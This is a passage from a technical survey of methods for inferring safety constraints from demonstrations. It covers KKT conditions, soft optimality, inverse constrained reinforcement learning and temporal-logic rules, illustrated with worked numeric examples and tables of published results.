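The method avoids the slow hit-and-run sampling, but it needs formulas for the dynamics, whereas sampling needs only a simulator. *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) criticises KKT methods for this requirement, since a closed-form model and its derivatives aren't always available. One possible solution is to fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, as *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual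 Regularization* does.

### What the weaker assumption gives up

In the valve example, we can infer much less about the rule if the demonstrator is only locally optimal. Suppose the rule forbids a range of settings, from a to b, and the demonstrator again chooses 2. If she is globally optimal, the whole range from 2 to 4 must be forbidden, because every setting between them has a lower cost than hers. If she is only locally optimal, settings just above 2 must be forbidden, but the forbidden range could be very narrow. A ban on settings from 2 to 2.1 explains her choice as well as a ban from 2 to 4.

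That also makes the weaker assumption safer. Suppose the ban covers only the settings from 2 to 2.5, and she stopped at the first obstacle without checking beyond it. A learner that uses the KKT conditions does not certify 3 as forbidden, but one that assumes global optimality does, even though 3 is permitted and was her ideal setting.

Chou and colleagues found the same pattern with a point moving in a plane around a box. In one layout, a wall with no thickness was enough to make the demonstrated paths locally optimal, so the learner couldn't certify any area. Assuming global optimality let it certify part of the box. In another layout, the demonstrations touched the box on opposite sides, and the learner could identify the whole box from the KKT conditions. They also prove that, for a given choice of shapes, any unsafe state that can be learned from locally optimal demonstrations can also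 be learned from globally optimal ones.

The proof assumes that the learner has sampled every lower-cost trajectory, which no real sampler does. Although the KKT conditions are less informative in theory, they can be more informative in practice when sampling is difficult.

### Imperfect demonstrations and uncertain costs

Human demonstrations are rarely even locally optimal because people's hands wobble, so the exact conditions may have no solution. Chou and colleagues therefore strictly enforce only feasibility and the signs of the multipliers, and let stationarity and slackness fail slightly. The program chooses the θ that minimizes the *residual*, which is the total amount by which stationarity and slackness differ from zero over all the demonstrations.

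Suppose the true limit on the valve is 2, and the demonstrator sets it to 1.9 once and to 2 once. From the first setting alone, the learner would infer a limit of exactly 1.9, with no residual to indicate the error. The second setting rules out 1.9 because it would exceed that limit. The best remaining value is 2, with a residual of 0.22 from the first demonstration. If both settings had been 1.9, the learner would have kept the wrong limit.

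Chou and colleagues can't prove that the certified sets are correct when they use KKT residuals, because in general nobody knows how a given amount of suboptimality translates into a residual. They report that the sets still tended to be correct in practice.

The method can also treat parts of the cost function as unknown. If the valve's ideal setting is γ instead of 3, stationarity gives λ = 2(γ − u). The learner can then infer θ exactly without knowing γ, as long as it knows that γ is greater than u. For example, if it sees u = 2 and knows only that γ is between 2.5 and 4, the multiplier is positive for every possible γ, so θ must be 2. If γ might be 2, the multiplier might be 0, and the learner can infer only that θ ≥ 2.

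For trajectories, the unknown cost weights become additional variables in the program, which remains linear as long as the cost is linear in the weights. The learner then certifies only what holds for every permitted set of weights. Chou and colleagues compared two cases using the same demonstrations around a box. With 20 unknown weights, each between 0.001 and 5, the learner recovered the box exactly. With two unknown weights, each between −5 and 5, it learned nothing, because negative weights allow for a demonstrator who prefers a long path, and that preference would explain the detour without an obstacle. The amount of uncertainty about the cost therefore matters less than whether some possible cost explains the behaviour without a rule.

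Such a cost always exists if the learner allows a flexible enough class of costs. A demonstrator who minimises (u − 3)² + 2u with no limit also chooses 2, because the slope of the extra term equals the limit's multiplier. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) gives the corresponding result for several agents with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and shared linear limits. Their equilibrium is also an equilibrium of a game without limits in which each cost has an additional linear term. The learner must again choose between a penalty and a prohibition, and the KKT conditions settle the choice only if the learner excludes such costs beforehand.

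### The bartender and the quadrotor

Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm serving drinks at a bar. A person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality, and they were not exactly optimal. The learner had to find 15 numbers: three for the edges of the bar top, two for the cabinet, six for how far the hand could tilt, and four for a region around the customer where sweeping movements might seem aggressive. The arm also had to avoid the furniture, so the program checked 18 points along its length at each moment.

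Solving for all 15 numbers took 17.2 seconds, and the certified safe and unsafe sets matched the true ones. The earlier sampling method learned the tilt limits fairly well from the same demonstrations but failed to identify the bar top and the cabinet as unsafe. The 18 points made its program too large to use enough sampled trajectories.

In a second test, the arm carried a heavy object near glassware, and the rule was to stay outside an elliptical cylinder. Two demonstrations were enough to classify every point correctly. The planner could then query the learner about individual points while planning new movements. Each query took about 0.07 seconds, and planning took two minutes for one movement and six minutes for another.

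A harder test used a simulated quadrotor carrying a fragile load. The learner had to use six computer-generated demonstrations to find 23 numbers describing two buildings and the limits on the quadrotor's tilt, rotation rates and controls. It had only a range for the six cost weights, from 0.01 to 3. Solving took 19.4 seconds. Chou and colleagues plot the accuracy for this test but don't tabulate it. The sampling method did about as well as the learner on some of the simpler limits but poorly on the unsafe sets and the buildings, even though it was given the exact cost function.

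As with the sampling method, these small numbers depend on well-chosen demonstrations. A limit can be determined exactly only if at least one demonstration reaches it. With 15 limits and five demonstrations, each demonstration has to reach three limits on average, and in the quadrotor example each has to reach nearly four. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the reliance on luck or expertise by choosing which starts and goals to request next.

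### Planning when many rules still fit

Demonstrations in a cluttered home will never touch every cupboard and chair. A robot that stays within the certified safe set may then have no path to the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) drops the assumption that the demonstrations are informative enough for the robot to plan with certainty.

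The method first finds every θ that satisfies the KKT conditions. It does this by finding the largest box of θ values that all satisfy them, removing it and repeating until no such values are left. If the unsafe set is a union of boxes, this finds all the values in a finite number of rounds. The learner then starts from a prior over θ, deletes the values that don't satisfy the conditions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the prior over the valve's limit was uniform from 0 to 10 and the demonstrator chose 3, the updated distribution is uniform from 3 to 10, so opening the valve to 5 is permitted with probability 5/7, or about 71%.

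The robot can use these probabilities to balance efficiency against risk, and it updates them with what it senses as it moves. In simulations of an arm and a quadrotor with up to 30 dimensions of uncertainty, Chou and colleagues report that the robots behaved more safely and efficiently than with the alternatives they tried.

The drawback is that plans may now break the rule, and the stated risk of this depends on the prior. It also depends on the simplifying assumption that a demonstration is equally likely under every rule for which it is locally optimal. If one rule leaves a single locally optimal path and another leaves two, a demonstrator may well be half as likely to take a particular path under the second rule, but the assumption ignores this difference.

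### Constraints without a given shape

A few boxes approximate a tree poorly, and each additional box adds binary variables that can make the program exponentially slower to solve. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, remove the need to choose a shape. They noticed that the KKT conditions contain information about the boundary that doesn't depend on how the boundary is represented.

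For each moment of each demonstration, the learner first sets the unknown rule's multiplier to zero and checks whether the known rules can still balance the cost. If they can't, the demonstration must be touching the unknown boundary at that moment. For the valve at u = 2, setting λ to 0 turns stationarity into −2 = 0, so the limit must be active. The test can miss some contacts. If the limit is 3 and the demonstrator chooses 3, she is on the boundary but has no reason to cross it, so the equations balance without the limit.

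The learner then works out which way the boundary faces at each contact. It can find the direction of the gradient but not its size, because doubling the gradient and halving the multiplier leaves their product unchanged. For example, u − 2 ≤ 0 and 5(u − 2) ≤ 0 are the same rule, with multipliers of 2 and 0.4. Not knowing the size matters little, since it doesn't affect the boundary's position or angle.

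A *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, then fills in the rest of the boundary. Its predictions are precise near the contacts and less certain farther away, so a planner can search for paths that are safe with a chosen probability. Chou and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, a three-link arm and a quadrotor flying around a tree-like obstacle, and they report better accuracy than methods that needed more prior knowledge.

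The new method no longer needs a list of shapes, but it still needs the cost function, and it gives probabilities instead of certainty. Those probabilities are correct if the true constraint is a typical draw from the Gaussian process that the learner started with. This is an assumption about smoothness that a building with sharp corners may not satisfy.

### Estimating the cost before the constraint

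In *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024) relax the assumption of a known cost in a different way. An unknown constraint changes behaviour only when it is active, so the rest of the demonstration should reveal the demonstrator's cost. They assume this cost is quadratic and estimate its weights separately for every three consecutive points. Unusual estimates probably mean that a constraint is active, so they discard those segments, estimate the weights again from all the remaining ones, and then use the KKT conditions to find the constraint.

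They also measured the effect of guessing the weights instead. In eight simulated scenes with one to three obstacles, they moved a small amount of weight from one position coordinate to the other. The weights on the state add up to 1, so a shift of 0.01 is 1% of the total. Overlap is the area that the learned and true obstacles share, divided by the area that either covers.

| Shift in the cost weights | Scenes solved within ten minutes | Average overlap |
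|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.494 |
| −0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.744 |
| −0.001 | 4 of 8 | 0.744 |
| none (true cost) | 8 of 8 | 0.994 |
| +0.001 | 6 of 8 | 0.869 |
| +0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.494 |
| +0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.244 |
| +0.020 | 1 of 8 | 0.242 |
| cost learned from the demonstrations | 8 of 8 | 0.994 |

Eight scenes are too few for the individual figures to be reliable, but an error of half a percent in the weights prevented a solution in most of them. The quadrotor's learner could handle a wide range of possible weights because it treated them as unknown and could adjust them. When the weights are fixed at slightly wrong values, they leave a small discrepancy at every moment, which the learner can only account for with constraints.

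The learned cost did as well as the true one, with an average error below one part in a trillion, because the simulated demonstrations were perfectly optimal. Chaubey and colleagues also guided a real robot arm by hand to tip a ball out of a cup into a bucket. Many segments looked constrained only because the person had moved inefficiently. The method still located the constraint, partly because several demonstrations provided enough good segments to estimate the cost. It would have more trouble with a constraint that is active nearly all the time, since few segments would then show what the demonstrator wanted.

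### Noisy controllers and several agents

All these methods treat a demonstration as a plan carried out exactly. Real machines get pushed off course and correct themselves using imperfect sensors. Suppose the valve can slip by up to 0.5 in either direction after the demonstrator sets it. If the limit is 2, she sets the valve to 1.5 so that it stays within the limit even if it slips. A learner whose model leaves out the slip infers a limit of 1.5. A learner whose model includes it applies the limit to the worst case, u + 0.5 ≤ θ. Stationarity gives a multiplier of 3, so the worst case must be exactly at the limit, and θ is 2.

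*Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) infers constraints from demonstrations by feedback controllers, which adjust their commands as measurements arrive. The learner sees the commands and measurements but not the full state. It applies the KKT conditions to the controller's whole feedback rule instead of a single path. In simulations with noisy data, the method recovered the constraints accurately. However, the learner must assume that the demonstrator planned for the worst possible noise, and must know how bad that noise could be. If the demonstrator was less cautious, the learner places the limit too far out.

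Other people add a different complication, because a rule such as "don't collide" depends on where everyone is. Suppose person A wants to stand at 0 and person B at 1 on the same line, but they must stay at least a distance d apart. They end up at −0.5 and 1.5. Someone who studies A alone might infer a wall at −0.5, but A would move to 0 if B left. If each person minimises the squared distance from their preferred spot, both stationarity conditions give the distance rule a multiplier of 1. Because the multiplier is nonzero, the rule must be active, so d is exactly 2.

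Two agents are in a *local Nash equilibrium* when neither can do better by making a small permitted change while the other stays the same. In *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) put the KKT conditions of all the agents into one mixed-integer program. They prove that the certified sets lie inside the true ones and report accurate results in simulation and on real robots.

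There can be many such equilibria, and as *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) points out, moving between them may help one player and hurt another. With the same d, A could stand at −1 and B at 1, so that A makes all the effort. Both arrangements reveal the same distance, so the learner doesn't need to know why the two settled on one over the other. But it has to know what each wants, and each has to respond well to what the other actually does. If A steps back too far because she expects B to come closer, and B doesn't, a learner using Zhang and colleagues' conditions will interpret her mistake as a rule that requires more distance.

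## Learning from demonstrators who are only roughly optimal

Someone crossing a living room may drift, hesitate or pass the sofa on the longer side, so that her path is neither globally nor locally optimal. A learner can still use it if it has some idea of how far from optimal she tends to be. Two common ways to make that idea precise are to limit how far a demonstration's cost can exceed the optimal cost, and to give each permitted trajectory a probability that falls as its cost rises.

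### A known margin of error

Chou and colleagues built the first option into their 2018 method. Suppose a demonstration costs c, the best permitted trajectory costs c*, and the learner knows that the demonstration exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction δ:

c* ≤ c ≤ (1 + δ)c*.

*Bounded suboptimality* assumes that the demonstration's cost c is at most 1 + δ times c*, the lowest cost of any permitted trajectory, so c* is at least c/(1 + δ). A trajectory that obeys the known rules and costs less than c/(1 + δ) is cheaper than every permitted trajectory, so it must break the unknown rule. A trajectory that costs between c/(1 + δ) and c may also break the rule, or it may be a better route that the demonstrator overlooked.

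In the room with three rows and five columns, the woman took ten steps. She passed up four crossings that would have taken two, four, six and eight steps. The table shows what the learner can conclude from her walk as the margin grows.

| Margin δ | Cut-off c/(1 + δ) | Middle cells certified unsafe | Rules left (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | 8 steps | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 5 steps | 2 | 4 |
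| 150% | 4 steps | 1 | 8 |
| 400% | 2 steps | 0 | 16 |

The room is an easy example because her detour was five times as long as the shortest crossing. Real detours are often small. Walking around a chair might turn a 10-metre walk into one of 10.5 metres. With a margin of 10%, the cut-off is 10.5/1.1, or about 9.5 metres. Even the straight line is longer than that, so the learner finds out nothing about the chair.

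Chou and colleagues therefore also tried a graded version, in which a trajectory just below the demonstration's cost counts as weak evidence. They recorded human steering commands in a driving simulator, where the task was to drive around an orange box and between some trees. For a demonstration of cost c, they treated every trajectory cheaper than 0.9c as certainly unsafe, which corresponds to a δ of about 11%. Between 0.9c and c, the probability that a trajectory of cost c′ was unsafe fell in a straight line from 1 to 0:

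1 − (c′ − 0.9c)/(0.1c).

A trajectory with cost 0.95c was thus unsafe with probability 0.5. These probabilities were used in the version of the program that gives each cell a number between 0 and 1. The numbers along a trajectory then have to add up to at least its probability of being unsafe, rather than at least 1.

The error in the learned map was the highest of all the experiments in the paper. Chou and colleagues expected this, since some trajectories were probably mislabeled. As with Dubins' car, their guarantee on the certified cells gives very little information here, because the longest trajectory lasted 19.1 seconds.

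The demonstrations can't determine the margin δ, because a recording of a 10.5-metre walk looks the same whether the walker was careless or had a chair in her way. If the learner sets δ too low, it certifies routes as unsafe when she merely failed to notice them.

### Making cheaper trajectories more likely

The straight-line probabilities in the driving experiment were a convenient guess. *Soft optimality* replaces them with a model of how the demonstrator chooses.

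Suppose the learner knows which trajectories are permitted and what the demonstrator's trajectories cost on average. Many probability distributions fit those two facts, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one. In symbols, it maximises −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ) over the permitted trajectories, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and the average cost having the given value. With multipliers λ and β for those two conditions, setting the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero gives

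−log P(ξ) − 1 + λ − βc(ξ) = 0,

and therefore

P(ξ) = e^(−βc(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−βc(ξ)) over all permitted trajectories. Trajectories that break a rule have probability 0. Each additional unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by e^β, so β measures how strongly the demonstrator cares about cost. At β = 0 she chooses among the permitted trajectories at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the cheapest. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this model in 2008 for learning rewards, and it also works for rules about order and timing.

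Now suppose the learner considers adding a rule. Let p be the total probability, under the current rules, of all the trajectories that the new rule would forbid. The rest have total probability 1 − p, so the new rule shrinks Z to (1 − p)Z and makes each remaining trajectory 1/(1 − p) times as likely. If N independent demonstrations all obey the new rule, their joint likelihood grows by a factor of

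(1 − p)^(−N).

If even one demonstration breaks the rule, the likelihood drops to zero, so the evidence for a rule depends on how often we would expect the demonstrator to break it if it didn't exist.

Three routes have costs of 1, 2 and 3. The demonstrator makes three trips and takes the second route each time. The last column of the table assumes that the learner starts out 99% sure that the lowest-cost route is open, as in the first section.

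| β | Expected share of the cheapest route if open | Increase in likelihood from closing it | Belief that it is closed, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.4-fold | 3% |
| 1 | 67% | 27-fold | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 8,160-fold | 99% |

All three rows describe the same three trips. At β = 3, the learner's model gives her a 95% chance of taking the cheapest route if it is open, so three trips without it are nearly conclusive evidence that it isn't. At β = 0, the model assumes she ignores cost, and the trips are weak evidence, only because someone choosing at random would probably have used the cheapest route at least once if it were open. In the limit of very large β, a single trip is conclusive, as in the earlier argument that assumed she was exactly optimal. The choice of β therefore determines how strongly each demonstration counts as evidence, and the three trips alone can't show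 which value is right.

The model assumes that any inefficiency is random, independent from one trip to the next, and rarer the larger it is. A demonstrator who takes the second route out of habit doesn't fit the model.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

Adding a prohibition that the demonstrations obey never lowers their likelihood. In the three-route example with β = 1, closing the cheapest route raises the likelihood 27-fold, and closing the third route as well raises it 68-fold. A learner that only maximised the likelihood would forbid everything nobody had demonstrated, which is the trivial solution from the first section.

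Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry deal with this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by adding small prohibitions one at a time and stopping early. Each candidate bans a single state, a single action or a single feature. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Work out how a softly optimal demonstrator would behave under the rules found so far.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, calculate the share p of her trajectories that would violate it. A trajectory counts once, however many times it enters the state in question.
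3. Add the candidate with the largest p.
4. Repeat until the next addition would barely improve the fit.

Finding the best combination of prohibitions would take far too long because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The greedy version, which adds one prohibition at a time, has a guarantee that comes from a well-known covering problem. After two additions, it has ruled out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would have. After three, it has ruled out at least 70% as much as the best possible set of three, and the guarantee stays above about 63% however many it adds.

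Scobee and Sastry measure the fit with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which describes how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. They chose it over the likelihood, which depends on the number of demonstrations. Adding a prohibition that all the demonstrations obey lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p), and the algorithm stops when the best remaining candidate would lower it by no more than a threshold. At their preferred threshold of 0.1, the algorithm keeps adding prohibitions as long as p is above about 9.5%.

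In the three-route example with β = 3, closing the best route lowers the divergence by 3.0. Closing the third route would lower it by only 0.05 more, so the algorithm leaves that route open. With β = 1, closing the third route lowers the divergence by 0.31, so the algorithm closes it too. A learner that underestimates how careful the demonstrator is predicts that she will sometimes take the worse route, and when she never does, it infers that a rule forbids it.

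The stopping rule's threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the rule accepts the same prohibition on very different amounts of evidence. If a prohibition has a p of 9.5%, three demonstrations that obey it raise its likelihood by a factor of only 1.35, while 100 raise it by a factor of about 22,000. More demonstrations do help indirectly, because they pass through more states and so remove candidates from the list.

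Scobee and Sastry observed this in a simulated nine-by-nine grid, with 100 demonstrations going from one bottom corner to the other. The algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature first, then a forbidden action and then forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for the right-hand corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. False prohibitions became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned rules matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the rules were wrong.

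Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor that they divided into one-foot squares. They did not know the volunteers' cost function, so they first estimated it from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. This neatly separates preferences from prohibitions, but it requires recording people before the rule applies. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, though ruling those out already made visits to the others unlikely, and it also marked three free squares.

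The method still requires every demonstration to obey every rule. If one volunteer in a hundred steps on the obstacle, the algorithm can no longer forbid that square. The likelihood formula is also exact only when each action has a predictable result. Otherwise a demonstrator may end up on a bad route by accident, so later methods use a version of maximum entropy that doesn't treat chance outcomes as the demonstrator's choices.

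### Replacing the list with a neural network

A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so a method can't try them one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehryar Malik, Usman Anwar and colleagues, keeps the same likelihood but replaces the list of states with a neural network ζ, which takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The value of ζ for a whole trajectory is the product of these numbers.

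The learner improves the network by following the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is

(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the learner's own trajectories).

Here the learner's own trajectories are those of a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that it has trained to earn as much reward as the current network allows. Each round of the method therefore has two steps:

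1. Train a policy to maximise the reward, plus some randomness to match the soft-optimality model, while keeping to the current constraint.
2. Compare its trajectories with the demonstrations. Raise ζ where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy does, and lower it where the policy goes more often.

The rounds continue until the two sets of trajectories match. With the three routes and β = 1, the initial policy takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, while the demonstrator always takes the second. The first update therefore lowers ζ sharply for the first route and slightly for the third. Once the first route is ruled out, the policy takes the third 27% of the time, so the next update lowers ζ for that route again.

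To keep the network from forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do, Malik and colleagues add a term that rewards values of ζ close to 1. This term has much the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the aim of these methods as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. Researchers using them still have to judge how strongly to prefer a small set.

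Training a new policy after every small change to the network is slow. Malik and colleagues therefore reuse trajectories from an older policy, giving more weight to those the current network permits more readily, and train a new policy when the old one is too far out of date. When they removed either the reweighting or the check on the policy's age, performance on a simulated running robot got worse.

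They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, an agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a marked tile. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The other two tasks used simulated robots, one of them with 113 state variables. These robots move more easily backwards than forwards, but were forbidden to go past a certain point behind them. In all three tasks, the agent with the learned constraint performed as well as the demonstrator, and so did an adapted imitation method. A plain classifier, trained once to tell the demonstrator's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

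The imitation method fell behind only in the first section's test on new robots. Robots using its constraint or the plain classifier's never broke the true rule, but earned less reward than robots given no information about the rule. Malik and colleagues conclude that these two constraints forbade too much. So a constraint can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong in places where neither the demonstrator nor the learner had any reason to go.

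The method needs a simulator in which the learner can try out its policies, but it doesn't need formulas for the dynamics. Later *offline* methods use only stored data.

### Several possible constraints instead of one

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm and Malik and colleagues' network each return one constraint, even when others fit nearly as well. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that the learner can instead multiply the same likelihood by a prior and keep a probability for every possible constraint.

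Suppose that, before the three trips, a Bayesian learner thinks the first and third routes each have a 10% chance of being closed, independently. With β = 1, the trips raise these chances to 77% and 20%, which seems reasonable given the evidence from three trips. Maximum likelihood alone would have treated both routes as closed.

The drawback is that the learner has to keep track of many constraints at once. Liu and colleagues list a Bayesian method for small worlds with discrete states and another for continuous worlds. The second uses *variational inference*, which approximates the distribution with a simpler one. The result still depends on β and on the prior. At β = 3, the same trips would make the learner more than 99% sure that the first route is closed.

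### Constraints that hold only on average

A household might try to use no more than three units of fuel per trip on average. Its fast route uses five units and its slow route uses two, so it can take the fast route on at most one trip in three. A learner looking for forbidden routes finds both in the recordings and infers that both are allowed. It then takes the fast route every time and uses five units per trip.

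In the recordings, the household takes the slower route twice as often as the faster one. Sloppiness doesn't explain this either, because under soft optimality with both routes open, the household would choose the faster route at least as often as the slower one, whatever the value of β. A cap on the average explains why it favors the slower route.

Ashish Gaurav and colleagues developed a method for such caps in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. It looks for a function that assigns each state and action a constraint cost, separate from the cost the demonstrator minimises. The learner keeps a collection of policies and alternates between two steps:

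1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average constraint cost below the cap, and add it to the collection.
2. Change the constraint costs so that even the cheapest policy in the collection becomes as expensive as possible, while the demonstrator's average stays below the cap.

They prove that if only one policy earns the demonstrator's reward, this process ends with a policy that produces the demonstrator's trajectories. The constraint costs may still be wrong, though, because the theorem only covers behaviour. In the fuel example, the first policy always takes the fast route. If constraint costs can't be negative, the second step gives that route the highest possible cost, 9, and the slow route a cost of 0, which keeps the household's average at 3. The next policy takes the fast route on one trip in three, as the household does, and the process ends. But the true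 costs were 5 and 2. If the household later lowers its cap to 2.5 units, it can take the fast route on 17% of its trips, whereas the learner would take it on 28%.

The practical version of the algorithm loses the guarantee. Gaurav and colleagues replace the second step with a simpler one that raises the average constraint cost of a mixture of all the policies found so far. Some of those policies resemble the demonstrator, so raising their cost conflicts with lowering the cost of the demonstrator's behaviour. They reduce this conflict by giving less weight to trajectories that look like the demonstrator's. They tested the method on artificial environments, simulated robots and recorded highway driving, and report that it still converged.

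### When constraint learning becomes reward learning

A constraint and a penalty can be interchangeable within a single task. Liu and colleagues show this for constraints that cap an average cost. If r is the reward and c is the cost, the best policy under the cap is also the best policy for the reward r − λc with no cap, for the right value of the multiplier λ.

Methods for learning constraints often solve three nested problems. They search for c, search for λ for each c, and train a policy for each λ. But if the learner can choose any c, including any multiple of it, it can learn λc directly as a single function. The search for λ is then unnecessary, and the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) make this simplification in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and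 report results at least as good as those of earlier methods on simulated control tasks.

This helps reproduce the demonstrations, but the right multiplier depends on the task. In the valve example, with an ideal setting of 3, a penalty of 2u has the same effect as the limit of 2. If the ideal setting later rises to 5, the limit still holds the demonstrator at 2, but the penalty must be 6u to have the same effect. A learner that keeps the 2u penalty opens the valve to 4.

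Demonstrations of several tasks make this kind of mistake less likely, because the same penalty has to explain all of them. A penalty of 2u accounts for the valve when the ideal is 3 but not when it is 5, whereas a limit at 2 accounts for both. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a multi-task method in which each task has its own known reward but all tasks share one constraint. The learner treats the constraint as a classifier that separates the states its own policy visits from those the expert visits.

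### Demonstrators who want different things

All these methods become less reliable when the recordings come from people with different goals. If one driver prefers the shortest road and another prefers the coastal road, a learner that assumes a single cost function may infer that the shortest road is closed to the second driver.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrators belong to a known number of types. Each type weighs the features of the environment differently, but all types obey the same prohibitions. Nobody tells the learner which type produced which trajectory. It starts with a guess at each type's weights and then repeats three steps:

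1. Calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Adjust the weights of each type to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Add prohibitions greedily, as Scobee and Sastry do, choosing from the states that no demonstrator visited and scoring each by how well it explains all the trajectories together.

The test used a six-by-six grid of grass, rock and water cells. Ten demonstrations came from a simulated walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. The learner identified both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, along with some dry cells that neither walker had visited.

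On a smaller grid of 25 cells, their method had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' network. If each cell is marked either safe or unsafe, an error of 0.25 corresponds to about six wrong cells and 0.027 to less than one.

A further test in the same paper suggests that this improvement did not come from the separate types. Shah and colleagues ran their method on 50 sets of mixed demonstrations, once with two types and once with a single type for everyone.

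| Measure (average of 50 runs) | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Share of marked cells that were truly forbidden | 86% | 87% |
| Share of forbidden cells found | 94% | 96% |

The difference of 0.004 is small compared with the variation in error between runs, which was more than 0.03. The version with one type already does about as well as the result they report against the older methods. Their method's advantage probably comes more from learning what the demonstrators want than from using separate types. The older methods take the reward as given, and here they had to fit two kinds of walker with one fixed reward. Two preferences on a tiny grid may also be too easy a test to show what separate types can add. On larger problems someone would still have to choose the number of types in advance, and Shah and colleagues warn that too few would force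 different preferences into one distorted reward.

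## Learning rules about order and timing

Nearly all the rules so far apply in the same way at every moment. An unsafe patch of floor is unsafe whether the robot reaches it first or last. Many ordinary instructions, however, depend on order. Under the instruction "Fill the cup, then grasp it, then deliver it without spilling", the robot may grasp the cup only after filling it, and tilting its hand does no harm until it is holding the full cup. A learner therefore can't judge any moment of this task without knowing what happened before it.

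### A language for order

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a way of writing such rules exactly. Its building blocks are *atomic propositions*, statements that are either true or false at each moment. The cup needs four:

- f: the hand is at the tap;
- g: the hand is around the cup;
- d: the cup is at the customer;
- l: the hand is level.

"And", "or" and "not" combine propositions within a moment, and three further operators connect different moments:

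- *always* p: p is true at every moment from now on;
- *eventually* p: p is true at some moment from now on;
- p *until* q: q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

The instruction then becomes

(not g until f) and (not d until g) and (eventually d) and always (if g, then always l).

In words, the hand doesn't touch the cup until the hand has been to the tap, the cup doesn't reach the customer until the hand has grasped it, the cup eventually reaches the customer, and the hand stays level from the grasp onwards. Each operator can also have a time window, such as "eventually, within 20 steps", so the language can express deadlines.

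### Where the regions are and what the rule says about them

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) splits the unknown formula into regions and structure. The *regions* are where the propositions hold. For example, the hand counts as being at the tap when it is inside a box around the tap. A few numbers describe each region, as with the obstacles in earlier sections. The *structure* is how the operators combine the propositions. The learner knows how many propositions there are, but may know neither their regions nor the structure.

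The demonstrator also chooses in two steps, first making a discrete plan of which regions to enter and when, and then following a continuous path that carries it out. The paper's main result is that these two parts need different assumptions. A learner that knows the formula's structure can find the regions even if the plan was poor, as long as the plan satisfied the formula and the path was locally optimal for that plan, but finding the structure requires the plan itself to be good.

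Suppose a corridor has positions marked in metres. Region A is everything at −2 or further left, region B is everything at 4 or further right, and people try to walk as little as possible. The learner knows the rule is "visit A or B" but not where A and B are. A woman starts at 3 and has to finish at 1. She could visit B in 4 metres, but she goes to A instead, which takes 8. Although her route is longer than necessary, she turns round at exactly −2, and the KKT conditions show that something kept her from turning sooner. That could only be a region she had to enter, so the edge of a region must be at −2.

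The same equations work for regions the demonstrator must avoid. The program gives each face of a region a yes-or-no variable for which side the demonstrator is on, which sets the direction in which the constraint pushes. Chou and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the structure and the cost function, the parts of each region it certifies lie inside the true region.

### Three levels of optimality

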